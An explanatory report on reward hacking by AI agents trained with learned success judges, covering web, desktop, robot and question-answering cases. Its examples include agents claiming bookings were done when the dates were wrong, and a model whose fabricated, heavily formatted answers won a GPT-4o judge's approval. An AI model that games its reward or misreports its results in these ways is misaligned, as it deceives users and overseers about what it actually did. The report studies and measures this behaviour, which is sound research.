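# How agents exploit learned success rewards when no task checker exists

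## What is a learned trajectory reward, and what counts as exploiting it?

A learned trajectory reward is a score that a trained model gives to the complete record of an AI agent's attempt at a task. Reinforcement learning then uses this score to improve the agent. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps through a browser, a computer or other tools. Developers use learned rewards when they have no program that can check whether the agent did what the user asked. The reward model makes mistakes, and training reinforces whatever the model accepts, so an agent can learn to earn reward through those mistakes. Researchers call this exploitation, or reward hacking.

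### A booking that went wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a double room at a hotel from 14 to 16 May, with breakfast. The agent opens the hotel's website, clicks 15 May in the calendar by mistake, chooses two nights and the breakfast rate, presses "confirm", and reports that the booking is done. The hotel now has a reservation for 15 to 17 May.

The full record of this attempt is a *run* (researchers also say trajectory or rollout). It contains the instruction, the pages or screenshots the agent received, its stated reasoning, its clicks and keystrokes, and its closing message. The *policy* is the agent's current rule for choosing its next action, and training changes this rule. A *demonstration* is a run used as an example, such as one in which a travel clerk books a room correctly on the same site. A *task checker* would be a program for this one task that searches the hotel's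 reservation records afterwards for a booking in the user's name with the right arrival, departure and breakfast.

*True success* means that the agent did the task, as careful human review or a sound checker would confirm. The run above failed by that standard, so it is a *false success* if a reward model accepts it.

Two rates describe how often this happens. In an invented example, people with access to the hotel's records review 100 runs and find 40 true successes and 60 failures. The reward model accepts 36 of the successes and 12 of the failures. Its *false-acceptance rate*, the share of failed runs that it accepts, is 12 in 60, or 20%. Its *precision*, the share of accepted runs that are true successes, is 36 in 48, or 75%. Precision depends on the agent's skill as well as on the reward model. On a harder task with 10 successes and 90 failures, the same error rates would give 9 true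 and 18 false acceptances, and precision would drop to 33%.

### Why there is often no checker

Whoever runs the hotel's servers can easily check a booking. In much academic work on web agents, researchers have similar access because they host the sites themselves. WebArena, a widely used benchmark, consists of self-hosted sites (a shop, a forum, a code repository, a map and so on) with functions that test the outcome of each task. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on such sites with a yes-or-no reward for task success, and needed no learned reward.

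Someone who trains on the live web sees much less of the environment's state. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that the true state of such an environment includes databases, files, network state and application memory, but that the agent receives only screenshots, page text or similar traces. The trainer who records the run usually has little more. A program could check the hotel's confirmation page instead of its database, but someone would have to write one for every site and task, and rewrite it when the page changes. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a visual web agent on about 2,200 tasks on live websites, with pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and changing pages, and note that such tasks often lack reliable rule-based verification.

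Open-ended requests are even harder to check. If the user had asked for "a quiet hotel near the station", many answers would be acceptable, and a string comparison couldn't identify them. *Weblica* (2026), which builds training environments for visual web agents, gives this as its reason for using a learned reward.

Hu and colleagues argue that a changed URL, a form's state or a database transaction is more objective evidence than plain text generation offers. They concede that rules based on such evidence remain incomplete for ambiguous goals and personal preferences. Even in the booking example, a program can be a poor checker. If it tests only whether the user has any reservation, it will accept one for the wrong dates.

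### Where a learned reward comes from

The most direct way to train a trajectory reward is on runs labelled as successes or failures. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for web agents on the WebArena sites, and called the resulting classifier an outcome-supervised reward model. They took training tasks that already had reward functions, reworded the instructions, changed details such as place and product names, and adjusted the functions to match. They then ran their own agents and several baseline agents on these tasks, which produced 12,200 runs, each labelled by a reward function. A language model with 8 billion parameters was trained to predict these labels. Its input is the instruction, the past actions and the HTML of only the final page, since web pages are long and the model's context is limited. The reward is 1 if the model gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO",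 and 0 otherwise.

WebRL trains a reward model because the tasks it adds during training have no reward functions, although its original tasks do. In each phase, GPT-4o writes new instructions, using ones the agent failed as seeds. The reward model learns from the reward functions' verdicts on the original tasks, then judges attempts at the new ones.

On the test tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller human-verified version of the benchmark, the classifier agreed with the reward functions 80.8% of the time. Qi and colleagues also report 79.4% agreement with human labels on a sample of 100 runs. GPT-4-Turbo, given the same inputs, reached 71.9% and 71.2%. With only about 100 runs, the classifier's agreement with human labels has a standard error of about four points. Accuracy also combines false acceptances with false rejections, so a figure of about 80% doesn't determine the false-acceptance rate.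 In the invented hotel figures, accuracy is similar on the easy and hard tasks (84% and 81%), but precision falls from 75% to 33%.

A reward of this quality can still improve an agent substantially. Llama-3.1-8B solved 4.8% of the 165 test tasks before training, 20.6% after imitating human demonstrations, and 42.4% after WebRL's reinforcement learning. But the classifier's input can leave out most of the evidence of an error. In the booking example, if the last page reads "Thank you for your reservation" and gives no dates, the only trace of the error is a calendar click in the list of actions, because the input no longer includes the page that displayed "15–17 May".

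Another kind of learned reward comes from *demonstrations* rather than success labels, through a model called a discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) studies this problem in simulated physical control, where the learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories, cannot ask the expert for more, and gets no reward signal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes training as a cycle of two steps. First, the discriminator learns to tell the expert's runs from the learner's while the policy stays fixed. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that the discriminator, now fixed, rates its runs as more like the expert's. The learner produces fresh runs, and the cycle repeats.

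In the hotel example, the two piles would be the clerk's bookings and the agent's. Nobody has to label which of the agent's bookings were right. A high score therefore means that a run resembles the clerk's, which can happen because the agent booked the right dates or because it shares the clerk's habits.

Most work applying this idea to language models concerns single answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell expert answers to text questions from the policy's answers. *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a discriminator to tell a large teacher model's responses from a smaller student's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) derives a continuous reward for text from reference answers. In robotics, *TAD* (2026) trains policies from a teacher's trajectories and points out cases where discriminator accuracy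 and task success diverge.

The closest equivalent for tool-like agents is probably InversePRM, which *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tested on ALFWorld, a text game with household goals such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. InversePRM uses transitions from expert play as positive examples and transitions from the current policy as negative ones. It scores single steps, not whole runs. Applying findings about discriminators to whole browser runs therefore requires extrapolating from these settings.

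The remaining option is to prompt an existing language or vision-language model to act as a *judge*, which receives the run and returns a verdict. *Weblica* prompts GPT-4o with the task description, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and reports 88% agreement with human evaluators. Yang and colleagues prompt GPT-4.1 with the instruction, the final response, recent screenshots and the history of tool calls and browser feedback. A prompted judge relies on its general training, which covers many web pages and booking forms but may not include any labelled runs of this agent on these tasks.

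A typical training run in OpenWebRL makes 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545. To reduce this cost, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's rationales and verdicts for 12,500 agent runs. On 500 further runs, the small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 in 89.8% of cases. This figure measures only agreement with GPT-4.1, so if both judges accept the wrong-date booking, the small judge's verdict is counted as correct.

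WebRL's classifier is also a fine-tuned language model that answers yes or no, and Yang and colleagues list it as a "trained judge". Its labels came from reward functions that inspected the outcome, whereas the other judge's labels came from another model's judgment of the record. Their percentages are not comparable because each measures agreement with a different source of labels.

Some learned rewards, called process rewards, score each step rather than the whole run. *Web-Shepherd* (2025), for example, assesses a web agent's steps against a checklist for the task. This report discusses process rewards where there is little evidence about rewards that score whole runs.

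### One round of training

Many recent systems learn from scores using group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same task several times, each run gets one score, and the algorithm compares the runs. For example, the policy might attempt the hotel booking four times, with a reward model scoring each attempt 1 or 0.

| Run | What happened | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
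| A | Booked 14–16 May and said so | 1 | +1 |
| B | Booked 15–17 May and reported the booking as done | 1 | +1 |
| C | Booked nothing and reported that it could not set the dates | 0 | −1 |
| D | Ran out of steps in the calendar | 0 | −1 |

The last column is the *advantage*, which says how strongly and in which direction training should push. For run $i$ with score $R_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

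where $\mu$ is the mean score of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Here both are 0.5, so the accepted runs get +1 and the rejected ones −1.

If a sound checker replaced the reward model, run B would score 0, the mean would fall to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. Run A's advantage would rise to +1.73, and the three failures would get −0.58 each. The single wrong verdict on run B therefore rewarded a bad booking, weakened the push towards the correct run, and strengthened the push away from run C, which had reported its failure honestly.

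The advantage then applies to everything the agent wrote in the run. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, each token (a word or piece of a word) in each turn contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximizes the sum of these terms. A positive advantage raises the probabilities and a negative one lowers them, and the clip removes any gain from moving a probability up by more than 28% or down by more than 20% relative to the policy that produced the runs.

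Every step of run B thus gets the same +1, including the sensible choice of the breakfast rate, the click on the wrong date, and the closing claim. The method relies on averages over many groups to separate useful steps from harmful ones, since useful steps turn up more often in accepted runs than in rejected ones, and harmful steps less often. Training discourages the click on the wrong date only if runs that contain it tend to score lower. Hu and colleagues put typical runs at 50 to 200 steps, so each score is spread over many steps.

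Yang and colleagues discard groups in which all runs score the same, because every advantage is then zero and the group provides no training signal. If a task is too hard for the agent, a sound checker would score all four runs zero and the group would be discarded. But if a fallible judge wrongly accepts one of those runs, the group is kept and the false success receives the full advantage of +1.73.

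In OpenWebRL, a run must also follow the required output format to get its positive score, and it receives a negative score for repeated format errors. WebRL trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of using GRPO, and it penalizes the policy for moving far from its predecessor. Neither scheme's update includes a term for the source of the score, so verdicts from a database check and from a judge model shown screenshots enter the formula in the same way.

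### What counts as exploitation

*Exploitation* is behaviour that earns reward through the reward model's errors instead of by doing the task. The main concern is behaviour that becomes more common in training *because* the reward model accepts it. For instance, an agent might stop opening the booking summary, where the wrong dates would show, and end every run with a confident confirmation. The agent need not intend to deceive; an update rule that favours accepted runs is enough. The wrong date in the original booking hardly counts as exploitation, because the agent misread a calendar, as it might have under any reward, and the reward model happened to accept the result.

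One way to tell the two apart is to imagine training the same agent again with a sound checker as the reward. If the agent still picks wrong dates about as often, the cause is its ability or the training method. If the behaviour disappears, the reward model's errors were sustaining it.

Random label noise is a different matter again. Let the reward model accept true successes with probability $a$ and failures with probability $b$, whatever else the run contains, and let $p$ be the policy's rate of true success. The expected reward is then

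$$a\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, this is $0.2 + 0.7p$, which can be raised only by raising $p$. Noise of this kind slows learning because it shrinks the difference between good and bad policies, but it does not change their ranking.

The ranking is no longer reliable when $b$ depends on what the agent does. Suppose the reward model accepts 5% of failures that the agent admits and 50% of failures that end with a confident confirmation. A policy that succeeds half the time and admits its failures earns an average reward of 0.475. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time and always claims success earns 0.66. Reinforcement learning will push the agent toward the second policy, even though it books fewer rooms correctly. An average error rate can't reveal this problem, because harmless noise and an exploitable loophole can produce the same average.

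*Overoptimization* means that the learned reward keeps rising during training while true success stalls or falls. Choudhury recorded a case in ALFWorld, using a step-by-step reward model trained on 10,000 runs. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward on validation data kept rising. He calls this reward hacking, which it is in the broad sense, but the two curves alone don't show how the agent got the extra reward. It could have been repeating one trick or drifting more generally into situations where the scores mean little.

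Exploitation can also occur without such a divergence. An agent might get better at reading calendars and, during the same training, get better at making its remaining wrong bookings look correct. True success would rise and the learned reward would rise faster, so a developer who watched only the direction of the curves would not notice a problem. Someone would have to measure success by means other than the reward to notice it, which is laborious without a checker. Choudhury leaves open how to detect overoptimization reliably without such measurements.

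## Has exploitation been observed in agents trained this way?

Exploitation has been observed, but only in a small number of runs, and few projects have measured success independently of the reward. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *SeekJudge* that, to their knowledge, they were the first to train computer-use agents on a model's verdicts instead of a benchmark's own checkers and compare the results. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

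### One web agent, three judges

OpenWebRL is the closest comparison on live websites. Yang and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate 412 successful runs by a much larger model. They then put it through 90 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, using roughly 54,000 runs in the main experiment. The agent could earn a reward only if it ended the run itself and gave a final answer.

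The agent was trained with three different judges: GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which was prompted to judge but not trained for it. The last two have about the same number of parameters, so size alone can't explain a difference between them.

Before reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 52.0% success on three benchmarks of live-web tasks. After training, it averaged 68.4% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 68.3% with the fine-tuned judge. The GPT-4.1 run scored higher on WebVoyager (595 tasks), at 74.1% versus 68.9%, but lower on DeepShop (150 shopping tasks), at 64.0% versus 68.7%. The DeepShop gap could easily be chance, given the small number of tasks.

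Yang and colleagues report that training with the untuned Qwen judge produced "higher training rewards but substantially lower evaluation success rates" than the other two runs, which they call clear reward hacking. They don't quantify the gap in the text. They also don't say whether success fell below its starting point, which would mean the reward made the agent worse, or only below the other runs, which would mean the agent learned less than it would have with a better judge.

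The higher reward is weak evidence by itself. A lenient judge gives higher scores to the same behaviour, so rewards from two judges are not on the same scale. The lower success is stronger evidence, because Yang and colleagues present the runs as a comparison of judges. If the rest of the training was the same, the change of judge caused the lower success.

Two other experiments in the same project show that the training method can lower evaluated success during training on a learned reward, which is why that control is needed. When Yang and colleagues reused each batch of runs for three passes of updates instead of two, training reward stayed high while evaluated success peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to the reuse of old data. GPT-4.1, their default judge, probably scored both the training runs and the evaluation. If so, a simple difference between two judges'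 errors can't explain why reward stayed high while evaluated success fell. In the other experiment, they replaced GRPO with plain imitation of the agent's own accepted runs, and evaluated success fell steadily to below 30%, while the GRPO run climbed above 50%.

A more serious weakness is that models also evaluated the agents. GPT-4.1 produced the scores used to compare the three judges on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 longer tasks. It was independent of the Qwen run, but it had been the training judge in the first run and the teacher of the judge in the second. The final benchmark scores rely on GPT-4o and o4-mini, which come from the same company as GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are fooled by the same kinds of run, some of the rise from 52.0% to 68.4% could be false successes. Yang and colleagues analysed 100 failed runs of the trained agent and traced 51% of the failures to blocked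 pages and other access problems, but reviewing failures can't uncover runs that a judge wrongly accepted.

### Runs scored by a judge and a program at once

Wan and colleagues avoid this weakness by training agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop operating system, with a program to check the outcome of each task. The tasks involved the Chrome browser, the presentation editor Impress, and the operating system itself, with only 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each area. For 75 training steps, both the reward model and OSWorld's checker evaluated every run, but only the reward model's verdict was used for training.

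They compared three judges. CUAJudge takes many screenshots from a run as a single input and answers yes or no. OS-Themis also answers yes or no, but divides the judging among several model agents. SeekJudge, their own system, turns the run into a text timeline, then inspects single screenshots for the details it needs, and returns a graded score that also reflects the quality of individual steps. The table shows how the share of accepted runs changed over training for agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three areas.

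| Judge used as reward | Change in runs the judge accepted | Change in runs the checker accepted | Judge's rate minus checker's, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | +30.1 points | +5.1 points | −7.4 to +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 points | +9.5 points | +8.2 to +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 points | +5.0 points | −16.9 to −13.9 |

CUAJudge's acceptance rate was 7.4 points below the checker's at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. The checker's rate rose only about a sixth as much as CUAJudge's. Both evaluated the same runs, so initial leniency in CUAJudge can't explain the change. The agent's behaviour shifted towards runs that CUAJudge accepts and the checker rejects.

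True success still rose by 5.1 points in that run, so the agent improved while also exploiting the judge. The other two judges did better, but the checker failed to confirm about a third of the rise under each. OS-Themis accepted far fewer runs than the checker throughout, yet the agent gained slightly more by OS-Themis's standard than by the checker's, so the size of the gap between judge and checker at any one time can mislead.

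The rule-based checkers also make mistakes. In a separate collection of about 1,000 runs, Wan and colleagues found 71 on which a strong judge, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, disagreed with the rule-based verdict. A human reviewer who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48 of them. This suggests the rules were wrong on roughly 5% of the runs, perhaps somewhat more, since the review covered only disagreements. Some of the unconfirmed successes may therefore have been real. An error rate near 5% could explain much of the 4.2-point discrepancy under SeekJudge. It could hardly explain the 25-point discrepancy under CUAJudge, unless training happened to steer the agent towards the tasks where the rules fail.

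Success rates on test tasks show the same pattern for this base model. Agents rewarded by CUAJudge averaged 25.1%, compared with 30.2% for agents rewarded by the checkers and 31.6% for those rewarded by SeekJudge. Based on the run-to-run variation that Wan and colleagues report, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so CUAJudge's deficit against the checkers is probably real. The deficit disappeared on a second base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, where agents rewarded by CUAJudge averaged 24.5% and those rewarded by the checkers averaged 22.9%. Whether CUAJudge is an adequate reward therefore seems to depend on the agent being trained.

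SeekJudge's result may not fully apply where no checkers exist, because Wan and colleagues used OSWorld's checkers to label the roughly 1,000 runs on which they fitted its last stage. That stage converts several sub-scores into a single reward. They repeated one of their six experiments with a version fitted on other benchmarks. Test success was 36.5% instead of 38.8%, still above the 30.4% of agents trained on the checkers' own verdicts. The repeated experiment covered only a few presentation tasks, so it is weak evidence that the advantage would persist in the other five.

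### A bad judge without proof of exploitation

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, report a failure that looks similar at first. Their agent practised on unfamiliar desktop programs, using tasks that another model made up. A reward model assessed each whole run and marked which steps had helped and which had caused failure, and the agent was rewarded for individual steps on that basis. Measured with OSWorld's checkers, the agent's success rate on tasks for the code editor VS Code was 13.0% before training. With an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the reward model, it fell to 11.6% after GRPO and to 10.1% after simple imitation of the steps marked correct. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that they had fine-tuned on GPT-4o's assessments, it rose to 34.8% after GRPO, and to 37.7% when they added a penalty for harmful steps.

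The apparent decline from 13.0% to 11.6% means very little. All these percentages fit 23 tasks attempted three times each, so the decline would be from 9 successes to 8 in 69 attempts. The substantial difference is that one agent nearly tripled its success rate, while another, trained with a different reward, showed no measurable improvement.

It is unclear whether the first agent exploited its reward, because Sun and colleagues don't report how that reward changed during training. Of the OSWorld runs that the untuned model accepted, only 27% were true successes when it received all the screenshots, and 42% when it received just the last one. Verdicts that inaccurate could stop an agent from learning even if the errors were random and offered nothing to exploit.

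### A robot arm and a question-answering model

All these measurements leave open what an agent does to win acceptance. Two cases from outside web and computer use are more concrete.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The only reward was a vision-language model's yes-or-no answer to whether the arm had succeeded, based on the task description and images of the attempt. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the simulator, which tracks the true state, never registered a success. The paper reports that such models often report success too early, as soon as the arm has picked up the object. If lifting the nut already earns full reward, the arm gains no further reward by learning to fit it onto the peg.

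In this case true success never declined, because the agent had none to begin with, so the task may have been too hard for the learning method. Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, is evidence against this as a general explanation. They changed only the instruction given to the judging model. A second model proposed new wordings, and the method kept those that classified clips from a few demonstrations more accurately, with a hundred times more weight on rejecting unfinished attempts than on recognising finished ones. They report better learning across a range of simulated tasks with the new instructions. The agent here learned physical movements from images, so the case shows that a prompted success judge can fail completely as a reward, but not how often it would do so for a language model in a browser.

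The other case concerns single text answers. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes an accident during a set of 16 training runs, which combined four language models with four mixtures of rewards. One run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of questions not used in training, rose from about 5% to about 95%. The other 15 runs showed no such rise.

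Su then searched the answers for the correct answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 47 answers (31.3%), about 40 of which lacked the correct answer. (Su doesn't explain in the post why this acceptance rate is so far below the 95% on the training curve.) Of all 150 answers, 10 (6.7%) contained the correct one, compared with 12 from the original model, so training had not improved the model's knowledge. The post's summary gives 6.7% as the share of *accepted* answers that were right, but its table shows that this is the share of all answers. Among the accepted answers, the share was about 15%.

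Training had changed the layout of the model's answers, which were now longer and had headings, bullet points, bold type and sections labelled "Key context", some of them fabricated. To test whether this formatting raised the score, Su had GPT-4o add it to other models' answers without changing their content, then had GPT-4o judge them again. The original model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When GPT-5 did the rewriting, it rose to 20.0%, while the exploiting model's score fell from 31.3% to 30.0%, which is consistent with that model already having most of the benefit of formatting. The test depends on the rewriting model leaving the facts unchanged. Su also ran the judge five times on the same answers, and the acceptance rate on SimpleQA stayed between 32% and 34%, so the judge's errors were consistent enough for a model to learn to exploit them.

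GPT-4o was fooled even though it had been given the correct answer, which a judge of web tasks usually doesn't have. The case also shows that new test questions give no protection if the judge used in training scores them. The same problem arises when GPT-4.1 evaluates a web agent that was trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt and didn't see the problem again in many further runs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the new prompt is safe, because the old one had produced the problem in only one run of 16.

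### The cases side by side

Successful training doesn't rule out some exploitation. *WebGym* (2026) reports that a simple reinforcement learning method substantially improved Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B as a web agent, and Yang and colleagues list its reward as a prompted judge. The reward could still have risen faster than the agent's actual performance, as it did under CUAJudge. The rate at which a finished product falsely claims to have completed tasks is also hard to interpret, because the model has usually been through several kinds of training and the rate alone doesn't show which of them caused the false claims.

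The table below includes two results from the previous section, by Qi and colleagues and by Choudhury. "Success" means success by the measure in the fourth column.

| Source | Reward during training | Task | How success was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 as judge | Live websites | GPT-4o and o4-mini as judges | Success rose from 52.0% to 68.4%; no exploitation reported |
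| Yang and colleagues | 8B judge fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's verdicts | Live websites | GPT-4o and o4-mini as judges | Success rose from 52.0% to 68.3%; no exploitation reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Untuned Qwen3-VL-8B as judge | Live websites | GPT-4.1 as judge | Higher reward, substantially lower success than in the two runs above |
| Qi and colleagues | Classifier trained on labelled runs | Self-hosted websites | Task checkers | Success rose from 20.6% to 42.4% |
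| Wan and colleagues | CUAJudge | Desktop tasks | Task checkers | Reward rose 30.1 points, success 5.1 |
| Wan and colleagues | SeekJudge | Desktop tasks | Task checkers | Reward rose 13.7 points, success 9.5 |
| Wan and colleagues | OS-Themis | Desktop tasks | Task checkers | Reward rose 7.9 points, success 5.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, marking steps | VS Code | Task checkers | No improvement on 13.0%; exploitation unproven |
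| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuned 7B model, marking steps | VS Code | Task checkers | Success rose from 13.0% to as much as 37.7% |
| Choudhury | Step-by-step reward model | Text game with household tasks | Success in the game | Reward kept rising while success fell from 82% to 70% |
| Gumbsch and colleagues | Prompted vision-language model | Simulated robot arm | Simulator's true state | Reward rose, success never came |
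| Su | GPT-4o with the correct answer | Factual questions | Search for the correct answer in the text | Accepted answers rose from 5.3% to 31.3%; answers containing the correct one went from 8.0% to 6.7% |

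## Why does training find the reward's mistakes?

In most of the training runs described so far, the learned reward rose further than true success. This can happen without the algorithm searching for errors, because its update treats real and false successes alike. How far true success rises, and whether it later falls, depends on the kind of reward and on which runs the errors affect.

### The curve that rises and then falls

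The best-known measurements come from models that answer single written prompts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of answers. Collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score, which the optimization never used.

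They optimized in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy. Best-of-*n* leaves the policy alone, draws *n* answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the initial policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores fitted

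$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The $\alpha$ term describes the gain from optimization and the $\beta$ term the loss that eventually overtakes it. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-*n* and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak it falls, although the proxy score keeps rising.

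Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons weakened the decline, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster.

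Noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the decline in gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, so each extra point of proxy score adds only half a point of gold score on average, but the gold score still rises. For it to fall, the relation between the two scores has to break down, and Gao and colleagues mainly attribute this to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces answers so long that adding length stops helping. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that their formulas might fail for models that can.

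Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had not given a clean formula for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) addressed this question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Optimizing beyond a $K$ of about $\log M$ therefore brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

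Under this formula, adding labels improves safety very slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000, which raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The peak gold score followed that curve closely for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The researchers selected and reweighted fixed sets of answers instead of training a policy, so the rule remains untested in reinforcement learning.

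### A yes-or-no reward has a different limit

Many rewards for agents are binary. This caps the score and lets us work out exactly what strong optimization produces in an idealized case.

Take a single task on which the starting policy $\pi_0$ succeeds with probability $p$. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the true successes and a share $f$ of the failures, so $f$ is its false-acceptance rate. Assume for now that its verdict on any particular run is fixed, and would be the same if it judged the run again. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

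$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\tau$ is a run, $r(\tau)$ is 1 or 0, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Aouad and colleagues give the standard solution to this kind of problem, which in this notation is

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

Each accepted run becomes more probable by the factor $e^{1/\lambda}$ relative to each rejected one. The factor is the same for all accepted runs, so the proportion of true and false successes among them never changes. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the rejected runs disappear. What remains is equivalent to running the untrained agent repeatedly and keeping the first run that the judge accepts. True success then equals the judge's precision on the starting policy's runs:

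$$P = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose 30% of an agent's runs succeed ($p = 0.3$), and the judge accepts 95% of successful runs ($s = 0.95$) and 20% of failed ones ($f = 0.2$). The judge then correctly accepts 28.5% of all runs and wrongly accepts 14%, or 42.5% in total. Training raises the learned reward from 42.5% towards 100%, while true success rises from 30% towards 28.5/42.5, or about 67%. About a third of the final agent's runs are failures that the judge accepts.

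On a task with $p = 0.02$, the same judge correctly accepts 1.9% of runs and wrongly accepts 19.6%. The reward again approaches 100%, but true success levels off at about 9%. The agent then succeeds more than four times as often as it did before training, but 91% of its runs are failures that the judge accepts.

Each task has its own limit on true success, so precision measured over many tasks together can be too optimistic. If half the tasks are of the first kind and half of the second, 47.5% of all accepted runs are true successes before training, but the limit for true success is 38%, the average of 67% and 9%. The easier tasks supply most of the accepted runs before training. After training, the agent gets accepted on every task, so the hard tasks supply half of the accepted runs.

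True success never falls in this model as long as $s$ exceeds $f$. The denominator of $P$ is a weighted average of $s$ and $f$, so it is smaller than $s$, which makes $P$ larger than $p$. As training approaches the limit, true success rises linearly with the reward. The slope is $P$ minus the fraction of rejected runs that truly succeeded. In the first example, the slope is 0.67 − 0.03, or 0.64.

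This slope helps to roughly interpret the desktop experiments by Wan and colleagues, where the checkers confirmed about two thirds of the rise in reward under SeekJudge and OS-Themis but only a sixth under CUAJudge. In the idealized model, a slope of a sixth means that the runs a judge accepts are only 17 percentage points more likely to be true successes than the runs it rejects. Either CUAJudge was that inaccurate on these tasks from the start, or it made errors more often as the agent changed.

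### Fixed errors and random errors

The 67% limit depends on the judge making the same mistake each time it receives the same run. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a judge whose mistakes are random. In their model, each verdict is independent, and the judge marks a failure as positive with probability $f$, whatever the failure looks like, and a success as positive with probability $s$. No failure is then reliably rewarded. True success tends to 100% whenever $s$ is greater than $f$, with noise affecting mainly the speed, and tends to zero when $f$ is greater than $s$. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, they added artificial noise to the rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when $s$ was greater than $f$ and fell when $f$ was greater than $s$.

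The table compares the two assumptions for $p = 0.3$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.2$, using the ideal solution at several penalty strengths.

| Penalty strength λ | Learned reward, fixed verdicts | True success, fixed verdicts | True success, random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.5% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 57% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 67% | 99.9% |

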